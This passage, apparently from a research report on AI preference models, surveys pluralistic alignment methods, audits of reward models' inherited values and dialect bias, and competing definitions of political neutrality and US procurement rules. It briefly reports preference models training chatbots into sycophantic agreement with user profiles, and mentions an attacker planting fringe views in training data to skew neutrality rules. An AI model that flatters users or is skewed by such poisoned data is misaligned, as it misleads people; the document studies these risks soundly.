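Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes explicit whose judgements count. A model learns to predict how each labeller would judge a text. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of labellers who fit it. Changing the jury could therefore reverse the advice about the expenses claim. Anyone who knows the jury's make-up can object to it, but the developer or the public still has to choose it. The method also needs enough judgements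 from each labeller to predict her verdicts, and the predictions may be least reliable for people who labelled few texts.

A developer can also train several preference models, each representing a different body of opinion. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to choose a small set of models whose combined choices match the split among labellers, without sorting people into groups beforehand. For the expenses claim, 60 per cent of the models in the set would score talking first higher, and the rest would score reporting higher. The chatbot could then present both answers, look for common ground, or pick one at random in those proportions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods meant to respect diversity can still end up with one answer if they select a single target from several acceptable replies. Presenting both answers avoids this, but the developer must still decide which views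 to include, and a user who wanted a recommendation may feel she did not get one.

### Protecting groups and fitting individuals

Average satisfaction can be high even when one group does badly. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) aims to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it can give a group of thirty people as much influence as a group of three million. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this method and Nash learning among the alternatives that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit. It also cautions that some of the connections to social choice are still "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

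Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose giving different groups different answers. Chatbots with user accounts already have information about their users, such as saved instructions and memories of earlier conversations. If half of users benefit only from reply A and half only from reply B, any policy that doesn't distinguish between the two groups achieves half the possible benefit, while a policy that is given each user's group can achieve all of it.

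If each user belongs to only one group, a developer can simply train a policy for each group. But a user may be an accountant, a parent and a Catholic, and twenty overlapping groups could produce about a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues' method trains a single policy and guarantees every group a worst-case distortion close to the lowest possible. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group shrinks. For the same accuracy, it needs about ten times as many comparisons in total when the smallest group makes up 1 per cent of users as when it makes up 10 per cent.

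Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results with held-back ratings. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix of answers. This means the best single mix would have given that group about 8 per cent more benefit than the method did, and 28 per cent more than Nash learning did. The method also reduced distortion in every group they examined, both in this test and in a second one that used ratings generated by a language model.

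Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice rarely harms anyone else. The developer must also name the groups before training and know which ones a user belongs to when she asks a question. Choosing the groups is a value judgement, because people who don't fit any named group get only whatever guarantee covers the whole population. Grouping users by age or gender might achieve little, because earlier studies found that demographic details were a poor guide to labellers' individual choices.

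Personal preference models fit scores to each user. No single user makes enough comparisons to train a whole model, so developers assume that people's preferences are mixtures of a few common patterns and use a handful of choices to estimate each person's mixture. The model would then give blunt replies higher scores for someone who has often preferred blunt advice. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they note calls to limit it.

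A personal preference model would also make sycophancy harder to avoid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile before a question increased inappropriate agreement, and a personal preference model could train the policy to agree in this way. Users who value loyalty and users who value honesty would get opposite advice about the expenses claim, and the developer would no longer have to rank the two values for everyone. But this counts only the user's preferences, even though the friend could lose her job and the employer has lost £40.

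## What values finished preference models turn out to hold

A finished preference model scores far more replies than labellers compared, so researchers cannot determine its values from the comparisons alone. They can, however, audit the model by giving it their own prompts and replies and recording the scores. In these audits, a model's "values" are its consistent tendencies to score some kinds of answer above others.

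### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open preference models to score one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of a word. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for models built from Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built from Google's Gemma 2. The researchers then sorted the tokens by score, which let them find each model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers without guessing which ones to test.

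The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and most ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for preference models. Their scores differed sharply, even between models trained by the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE", and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The same developer's Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

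To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between two Wikipedia subjects, such as bike lanes and sliced bread. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices. The rank correlations imply that two of the models would put a random pair of subjects in the same order about 78 per cent of the time, while a model and the visitors would agree about 65 per cent of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so disagreement with them is not necessarily a fault. The disagreement among the models matters more to a developer, who might expect highly ranked preference models to be interchangeable.

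The models also gave low scores to the names of some identity groups. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of some 7,500 subjects, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. In the one-word test, the two models that the researchers discuss most fully gave terms for Black people and gay people some of their lowest scores. Christian and colleagues suspect that models learn to mark down these terms because they appear unusually often in the unsafe or rejected replies in preference data. They could not confirm this, because developers document their training data poorly.

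A low score may reflect avoidance of a group rather than hostility to it. When the researchers searched for slightly longer answers with one Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and one about the worst thing. A model that had learned hostility to the group would probably have scored the word highly as an answer to "worst", so the pattern looks more like avoidance. This can still do harm if a chatbot learns to avoid mentioning a group that a user belongs to.

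The scores also depended on whether the question asked for the best or the worst. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few evasive ones, such as "depends", scored well on both, so the models did not treat "worst" as simply the opposite of "best". Most models separated good words from one another more finely than bad words when the question was positive. When it was negative, the ten models on average separated bad words more finely, although only five did so individually. People show a similar effect. They tend to pick the holiday with more attractions when asked which of two they would prefer, but they may pick the same one when asked which they would cancel, because it also has more drawbacks.

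Christian and colleagues suggest that labellers should perhaps not always be asked to choose the better reply, since this may leave preference models poor at telling bad replies apart. Their experiment changed the prompt given to finished models, not the question given to labellers, so the suggestion still needs testing. A developer could test it by asking half its labellers which reply shows more integrity and the other half which shows less.

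### What a preference model inherits from its base model

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Eight of the ten models showed this tendency on the "worst" question, but only two did on the "best" question. No labeller had a reason to reward a word for being common, so the researchers suspected the tendency came from the base models.

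The 2025 study gave only weak evidence for that suspicion. Preference models that shared a base model ranked tokens more similarly, but once the researchers accounted for each model's rank on RewardBench, the base model explained little more. The three highest-ranked models in the study were all built on Gemma, which made the effects of base model and RewardBench rank hard to separate.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and used them on the same ten preference models. They took the answer words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with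 others ("love", "family", "friendship").

On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as one would expect if it reflected values and not just a preference for certain words. The averages differed by about two-fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed a bell curve, one drawn at random from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group just over 60 per cent of the time.

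Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary covered five moral themes. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for fairness and authority higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But Gemma-based models also ranked loyalty words higher as answers to "worst", so they may only have a general tendency to score those words highly. Of the five themes, only care showed a clear reversal. The loyalty result therefore doesn't reliably predict that, in the case of the £40 expenses claim, a Gemma-based model would favour talking to the friend first and a Llama-based one would favour reporting her.

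### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If preference models inherit these leanings, the language models they are built on should show them too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

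They then compared the two families across the whole shared vocabulary. The formula for a policy trained with a penalty also works in reverse: from the probabilities of two language models, one can calculate the score that would have turned one into the other. The raw calculation gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by how likely the token was:

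score = ½ × (*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that Gemma gives a token and *q* is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40, the score is 0.225 × ln 8, or about 0.47. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a far larger ratio, but its score is almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience". With prompts in the same format as the training examples, the measure ranked all ten words highest.

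For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished the small Llama model from the small Gemma model. "Love" was at the opposite end, apart from a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size. Larger models may therefore carry stronger leanings into preference training, although the researchers did not train large preference models to test this.

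### How much the comparisons can change

The ten preference models came from several developers, who had used different data and methods. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own preference models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They used the same comparisons and training procedure for both, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. One set of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and another used between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback, a separate collection.

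With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, narrowed for about the first third, then levelled off without closing. As the comparisons pulled the models towards each other, the Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

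More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma in the Unified Feedback runs, but the researchers concluded that roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to mitigate it. They give no percentage for the reduction. For scale, Anthropic's whole 2022 project collected about 160,000 comparisons. A small developer with 20,000 could therefore expect its choice of base model to visibly affect its preference model.

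Even 100,000 comparisons did not always remove the differences between preference models built from different base models. In an exploratory test, the researchers added a model built from Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma did. The Qwen-based model still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data they tried. They also found a striking gap between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

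These experiments show why labels alone do not determine a preference model's values. Each comparison specifies only which of two replies should score higher, and many different scoring rules would fit the same comparisons. Suppose two developers train on the ten votes about the expenses claim, one starting from Llama and the other from Gemma. Both models could learn to score talking first 0.41 higher. But the votes don't cover whether to tell a friend's husband about her secret debts, so each model's scores on that question would depend on what it learned to treat as similar in pretraining.

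The policy also has inherited leanings, which the penalty in RLHF helps preserve. Christian and colleagues point out that loosening the penalty would address only half the problem, since the preference model would still pass on its own leanings.

A preference for "freedom" over "love" in a one-word answer may never affect the ranking of two ordinary paragraphs of advice. The 2025 study provides some evidence that it can, since it found similar patterns in longer answers built with a search algorithm, but those answers were often strings of fragments that no chatbot would write. Neither study trained a chatbot with the preference models to see whether its advice changed. The controlled runs are strong evidence that base models influence scores, but how much they influence conversations is still unknown.

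### Whose opinions the scores match

Survey questions offer a more natural test than one-word answers, because researchers already know how different groups of people answer them. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open preference models questions from American opinion polls and from PRISM, the international feedback dataset. For each question, a model scored every available answer. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, by the formula

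share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

and measured how far these shares were from the shares of people who had chosen each answer. A perfect match gets an alignment value of 1.

Suppose a model scores a question's two answers 1 and 0, which convert to shares of 73 and 27 per cent. If 60 per cent of the public choose the first answer and 40 per cent the second, the model's shares differ from the public's by 13 points and the alignment is 0.87.

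Alignment varied more between models than between groups. Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. These figures need careful interpretation because they depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. In the two-answer example, a model that scored the minority's answer very slightly above the majority's would give each answer a share of almost exactly 50 per cent and have an alignment of 0.90. Its alignment would be higher than that of the model that ranked the majority's answer first, although a policy trained hard on the first model's scores would learn to give the less popular answer.

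The ranking of groups by how well a model matches them is more informative, since the same spread applies to every group. This ranking was broadly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the American polls. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and matched those earning under $30,000 relatively well. They matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well. Part of this pattern may reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread, because middling shares match a divided group more closely.

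Elle also tested the models on stereotypes. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who planted the bomb, but the text does not contain enough information to tell. Across such questions, one model never gave its highest score to the answer that nobody can tell, while another strongly favoured that answer. On a separate test, UltraRM consistently scored stereotyped sentences above ones that contradicted the stereotype, but several other models showed no clear preference. A developer therefore cannot assume that one preference model's record on stereotypes applies to another.

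Describing a group in the prompt had little effect on the scores. Elle placed descriptions such as "I was born as a female" before the questions, in three formats, and found effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. Most models matched a group's opinions better without the description. Mentioning a neglected group to an existing preference model will therefore probably not make the model represent that group better.

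### The same request in another dialect

The way a person writes can affect the scores even when the meaning stays the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) started with 1,843 test comparisons written mostly in what they call White Mainstream English. They translated the prompts and replies into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, using rules that speakers had checked. They then counted how often 17 preference models gave the higher score to the reply marked as better.

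All 17 models did worse on the translated versions. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by as much as 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a reply that gave a number when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored mainstream versions of replies higher than the machine-translated versions, but the evidence for a general bias against the dialect is mixed. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher and two showed no significant difference. Awkward machine translation may explain some of the gap, since speakers had rated texts from one of the translation tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human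 texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which preference models do not normally score.

Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored a reply in standard English above one in the same dialect as the prompt. This may not be a mistake, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because a user's grammar should not affect whether a chatbot protects somebody's privacy.

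One likely cause is that preference datasets contain little African American Language. In Movva and colleagues' terms, these datasets can barely measure how labellers would judge a reply in the dialect.

### Which features raise the score

An audit can also use the comparisons a model was trained on to examine which qualities it learned to reward. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using two versions of a small open preference model from the OpenAssistant project, one trained with this data and one without. GPT-4 Turbo recorded which of 19 features each reply had. Two were the intended criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to a reply's score when the others stayed the same.

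Before the model was trained on Anthropic's data, being harmless lowered a reply's score by 0.85 points. Afterwards it raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Thousands of labels that directly address a tendency can therefore reverse it, which qualifies the findings about base models. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81 but remained positive, although nobody had made eloquence a criterion.

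After training on labellers' choices, the model scored the chosen reply higher in 74 per cent of comparisons, up from 57 per cent before. Revel and colleagues call the other 26 per cent "alignment resistance". In 8 per cent of all comparisons, the model agreed with the labellers before training but disagreed after.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word, because many of these comparisons had no obvious winner. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own labellers only about 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo rated the two replies as equally helpful and harmless in 73 per cent of the comparisons. Where the preference model got a comparison "wrong" both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labellers only 34 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent where the preference model was right both times. Some of the labels may have been mistakes, or the two models may both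 judge harmlessness by a standard that differs from the labellers'. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, and its feature labels themselves depend on GPT-4 Turbo's judgement.

Tone had a small effect of its own. In the 2024 preprint of *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues), a language model reworded 1 per cent of the comparisons while trying to keep the meaning, and the preference model's agreement with the labellers fell from 74 to 71 per cent. When the labellers' chosen reply became less positive in tone, the odds of the preference model switching to the other reply rose by 13 per cent. In the expenses case, a kindly worded suggestion to talk first could score slightly higher than a stern instruction to report, whatever the labellers thought of the advice.

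### Models and criteria that no audit has reached

Nearly all the audited models are small, open and a few years old. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of that year, and the model in *SEAL* has only 435 million parameters. Larger models might handle dialects better and recognise more stereotypes, but the comparisons between Llama and Gemma give no reason to expect larger models to lose their inherited leanings.

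The openly released preference models that Mire and colleagues tested include several from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and two from the InternLM project at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Christian and colleagues were therefore already too sweeping when they wrote in 2025 that no major company or nonprofit laboratory had openly released one. Outsiders can show how preference models of this kind tend to behave, but not how those behind the most widely used chatbots do. None of these audits covers the preference models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or recent versions of Claude, and the team that tested Claude 2's preference model for sycophancy included Anthropic's own researchers.

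None of the audits tests common sense or integrity directly either. The word lists for loyalty and fairness come closest to integrity, but a model can score the word "loyalty" highly and still give loyal advice a low score. A direct test would need fairly few resources. For integrity, researchers could train preference models from several base models on the same comparisons, with integrity as the criterion, then have each one score the two expenses replies in different tones and dialects. For common sense, they could have the models score "I agree" and "I disagree" as answers to Whiting and Watts's 4,407 statements, and check whether the two scores are close for statements that people disagree on.

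## Attempts to define and measure neutrality

Audits can show that a preference model leans one way, but calling that lean a bias requires some idea of how a neutral model would behave. An early proposal was that the training method itself could be neutral. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described DeepMind's plan for training AI systems on scores learned from a user's feedback. They claimed that the approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", as long as people could supply enough feedback.

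This is largely right about the training formula. If all ten labellers in the £40 expenses case reversed their votes, the same formula would put reporting openly 0.41 ahead of talking first, instead of 0.41 behind. But somebody must still decide whose votes to collect and what to ask. Leike and colleagues explicitly set those questions aside, including how to trade off different users' preferences, and considered only one system with one user. They also conceded that some preferences might take more feedback to teach than others. The later finding that leanings carry over from base models supports this.

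### Four meanings of "neutral"

A developer who wants neutral feedback has at least four definitions to choose from, and they recommend different replies.

Neutrality can mean taking no position. Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, argues that it is not a midpoint, because a political moderate's views are positions too. A neutral text presents each main view sympathetically, with its best arguments, and endorses none. A neutral answer about the expenses claim would give the user the case for talking first and the case for reporting, but no recommendation.

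Neutrality can also mean treating each side equally. By this standard, a chatbot that writes a persuasive speech in favour of a policy should write an equally good one against it. American broadcasting law once contained a related rule, the Fairness Doctrine of 1949. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, it required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and many people believe that it led stations to avoid controversy. Critics also object that such rules give fringe views as much time as well-supported ones.

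On a third definition, a neutral chatbot matches the population's views. If 60 per cent of the public favour talking first and 40 per cent favour reporting, the chatbot would give each recommendation to the same share of users. Researchers can use surveys to check whether a chatbot meets this definition. But each user's advice would depend on chance, and the right answer would change whenever public opinion did.

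Under the fourth definition, a reply is neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it at the same rate, even though they still disagree with one another.

### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed this fourth definition in most detail. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a chatbot's default answer on a controversial topic should be the one with "maximum equal approval". To find it, researchers would survey people on each side about whether an answer fairly represents their view among others. People can say yes even if they would never have written the answer themselves.

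Suppose two camps are equally large. Reply A wins approval from 80 per cent of the first camp and 40 per cent of the second, while reply B wins approval from 58 per cent of each. A developer who counted approvals would choose A, which averages 60 per cent against B's 58. Under Stray's rule, the developer would choose B. In a population of 200, four fewer people approve of B than of A, but approval in the second camp is 18 points higher.

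Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the rule formally. They first discard any reply if another does better with one camp and at least as well with the other. The remaining replies make up what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the reply with the smallest value of

|*s*₁ − *s*₂|

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two camps' approval scores. The first step matters because a reply that 30 per cent of each camp approved would be perfectly balanced, yet both camps like B better.

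When there are only a few replies to choose from, the measure of balance can affect which one is picked. If one reply scores 70 and 56 with the two camps and another scores 55 and 57, the formula picks the second, which lowers the first camp's score by 15 points and raises the other's by only one. A rule that maximised the lower of the two scores would pick the first, by 56 to 55. Stray and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference in their data, mainly because one kind of reply was already close to equal approval.

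The rule also ignores the size of the camps. If the first camp made up nine-tenths of the population, 76 per cent of all people would approve of reply A and 58 per cent of reply B, but the rule would still choose B. Stray regards this as a strength because it protects minorities. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of balance, such as approval in proportion to a camp's size, may sometimes be better.

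Stray's rule allows a chatbot's answer to change people's political opinions, provided that both sides think it presented their views fairly. He argues that a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments, or even lie.

### Who counts as a side, and what happens to facts

Someone must identify the sides before applying the rule. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. He acknowledges that an attacker could exploit this by making a fringe view look popular in a model's training data.

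Stray and colleagues later suggested a more exact test, based on research into fair representation. If an answer has room for *k* positions, it should include one that represents any like-minded group making up at least 1/*k* of the population. With room for four positions, a group needs to be at least a quarter of the population. The test depends on the size of a group, not the quality of its arguments. It also leaves out a persecuted minority of 2 per cent unless larger groups speak up for it.

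A rule based on approval is harder to apply to settled facts. If asked about the shape of the earth, Stray would tell most users simply that it is round, because constantly hedging such a well-supported fact would be tiresome. For a user who believes the earth is flat, he would include the best arguments for that view, partly out of respect and partly in the hope that the user will find the arguments for a round earth more convincing. He would also include them for everyone if an important policy debate ever depended on the question.

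Stray and colleagues add that people tend to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so seeking equal approval should make answers more accurate. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It seems least likely to hold where a falsehood has become a mark of group loyalty, because one side may reject any accurate answer.

Others object that treating unequal groups equally preserves the advantage of the stronger. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule favours smaller groups, which are often the less powerful ones, and that people often dispute which side has more power. They also want all sides to keep using the same source of information. For these reasons they would treat groups equally by default, but they accept that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some cases.

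### What happened when people rated the answers

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, many of them politically charged, and collected answers from five chatbots. They also had GPT 5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer contained a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each of 7,434 American participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

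The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to the side a participant took on each issue, regardless of their general politics.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, writing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, writing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
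| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Participants approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers from their own side. The balanced answer was also the best by the maximum-equal-approval rule on 60 per cent of the issues. Some issues were much harder to balance, though. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote that "There are not two sides of this coin", and on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one.

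Almost equal average approval from two sides can hide leanings on individual issues. xAI had told Grok's tutors to look out for "woke" bias, and the two sides approved of Grok's answers almost equally overall. But its answers leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action and conservative on deportation and transgender athletes, and these leanings cancelled out in the average. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer got more approval from one side and no less from the other.

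The study did not train a chatbot to seek equal approval, and it covered only American disputes. It also measured how people judge an account of a controversy, not how they judge advice.

### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no definition can deliver complete neutrality, partly because the ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone accepts. Staying silent is not neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Outsiders also cannot easily verify neutrality, since nobody can observe a developer's true intentions or foresee all the effects of an answer.

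Fisher and colleagues also give technical arguments against perfect neutrality. Training data and labellers have leanings, and because a model's output is partly random, the model could be neutral on average and still favour one side in a particular conversation. They accept that these arguments do not show that all models are equally biased, and cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

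"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" argues that full neutrality is unattainable and describes eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a chatbot can refuse the question, avoid it by giving related information, present all reasonable views, or take a side and say so. Across the whole system, developers can make the chatbot treat every user alike, make it adapt to each user's politics, or publish its leanings. The market as a whole could also offer many chatbots with different leanings.

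Each approach has drawbacks. Refusing to answer protects a developer from accusations of taking sides, but it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A list of all reasonable views can be long and can make weak claims look credible. Adapting to each user's politics carries the same risk of sycophancy as a personal preference model. Telling users about a bias does not remove it, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can still influence people who know about the bias.

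They also used GPT-4o to classify which approach existing models took. GPT-4o itself presented several views in 99.3 per cent of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69 per cent of questions based on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, for which the researchers had wanted direct answers. In a small check, two people agreed with GPT-4o's classifications only 75 per cent of the time, and all four models are now old. Still, the result for Claude shows that a developer must first decide which questions are open. Someone who doubts that human rights are universal could call a direct answer biased, and many others would object to a balanced one.

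### Truthfulness as an apparently neutral criterion

A developer might hope to avoid these choices by rewarding only truth. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tests whether this produces a politically neutral preference model.

Researchers trained preference models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets. One came from facts in Wikipedia, another from science questions, and a third from questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The fourth consisted of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. The researchers started from Pythia base models of three sizes and trained each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset five times.

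"On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models" tested the political lean of preference models trained on datasets of true and false statements. The test used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic in a similar style. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three publicly available preference models trained on human preference data also leaned left.

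The lean varied by topic. The table shows how much higher right-leaning statements scored than left-leaning ones. Each figure is the sum of the study's estimate for that topic and its estimate for political lean in general. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two kinds of model use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Models trained on human choices | Models trained on truthfulness |
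|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The researchers found political material in only about 2 per cent of one collection of truthfulness data and less than 1 per cent of the others, and removed it before training, so it probably does not explain the result. Writing style might explain it instead. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a model could learn to give both lower scores. A simple model based only on short sequences of words reproduced the pattern on the machine-written facts, but not clearly on the other three collections.

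The lean may instead come from pretraining, since every model trained for truthfulness began as a Pythia model. It may also come from the test statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have made the left-leaning statements sound more factual, or some of them may have contained more accurate claims, for instance on climate science, in which case the higher score would partly reflect accuracy. But accuracy does not easily explain the results on taxation and the death penalty, where right-leaning statements scored higher and much of the dispute is about values.

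Later evidence supports the finding only indirectly. Stray and colleagues measured a liberal lean in four chatbots, which is consistent with the finding, but they did not vary the training data, so they could not test whether truthfulness training causes the lean. A proper replication would start from several base model families and use statements written by people on both sides.

### What governments require

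The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means that models must answer truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that they must not slant responses towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public.

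The order gives examples of what conservatives object to. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, and another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other groups. Neither complaint depends on conservative values, since the first describes a factual error and the second describes a failure to treat similar requests alike. When Trump signed the order, however, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

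Liberal critics reply that the order takes a side by singling out DEI. Brookings, a Washington research institute, asks what being free of this "dogma" would mean in practice, since it surely cannot require algorithms to favour discrimination. The order also describes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI, so a model that accurately summarised research on discrimination in hiring could satisfy the order's first principle but appear to violate its second.

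Under the order's second principle, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can therefore comply partly by disclosing its instructions and test results, which resembles Fisher and colleagues' proposal to publish systems' leanings.

That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which repeats the definition of neutrality but leaves out the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for their rules on acceptable use, a technical summary of the model or system, resources for users and a way to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and for any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. OMB gave agencies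 until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, then tried to turn the principles into contract terms. Its March 2026 draft would have banned "partisan or ideological judgments" and would have let the government run automated tests on systems and suspend those that failed, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). A revised draft still drew complaints from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, Will reported that August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

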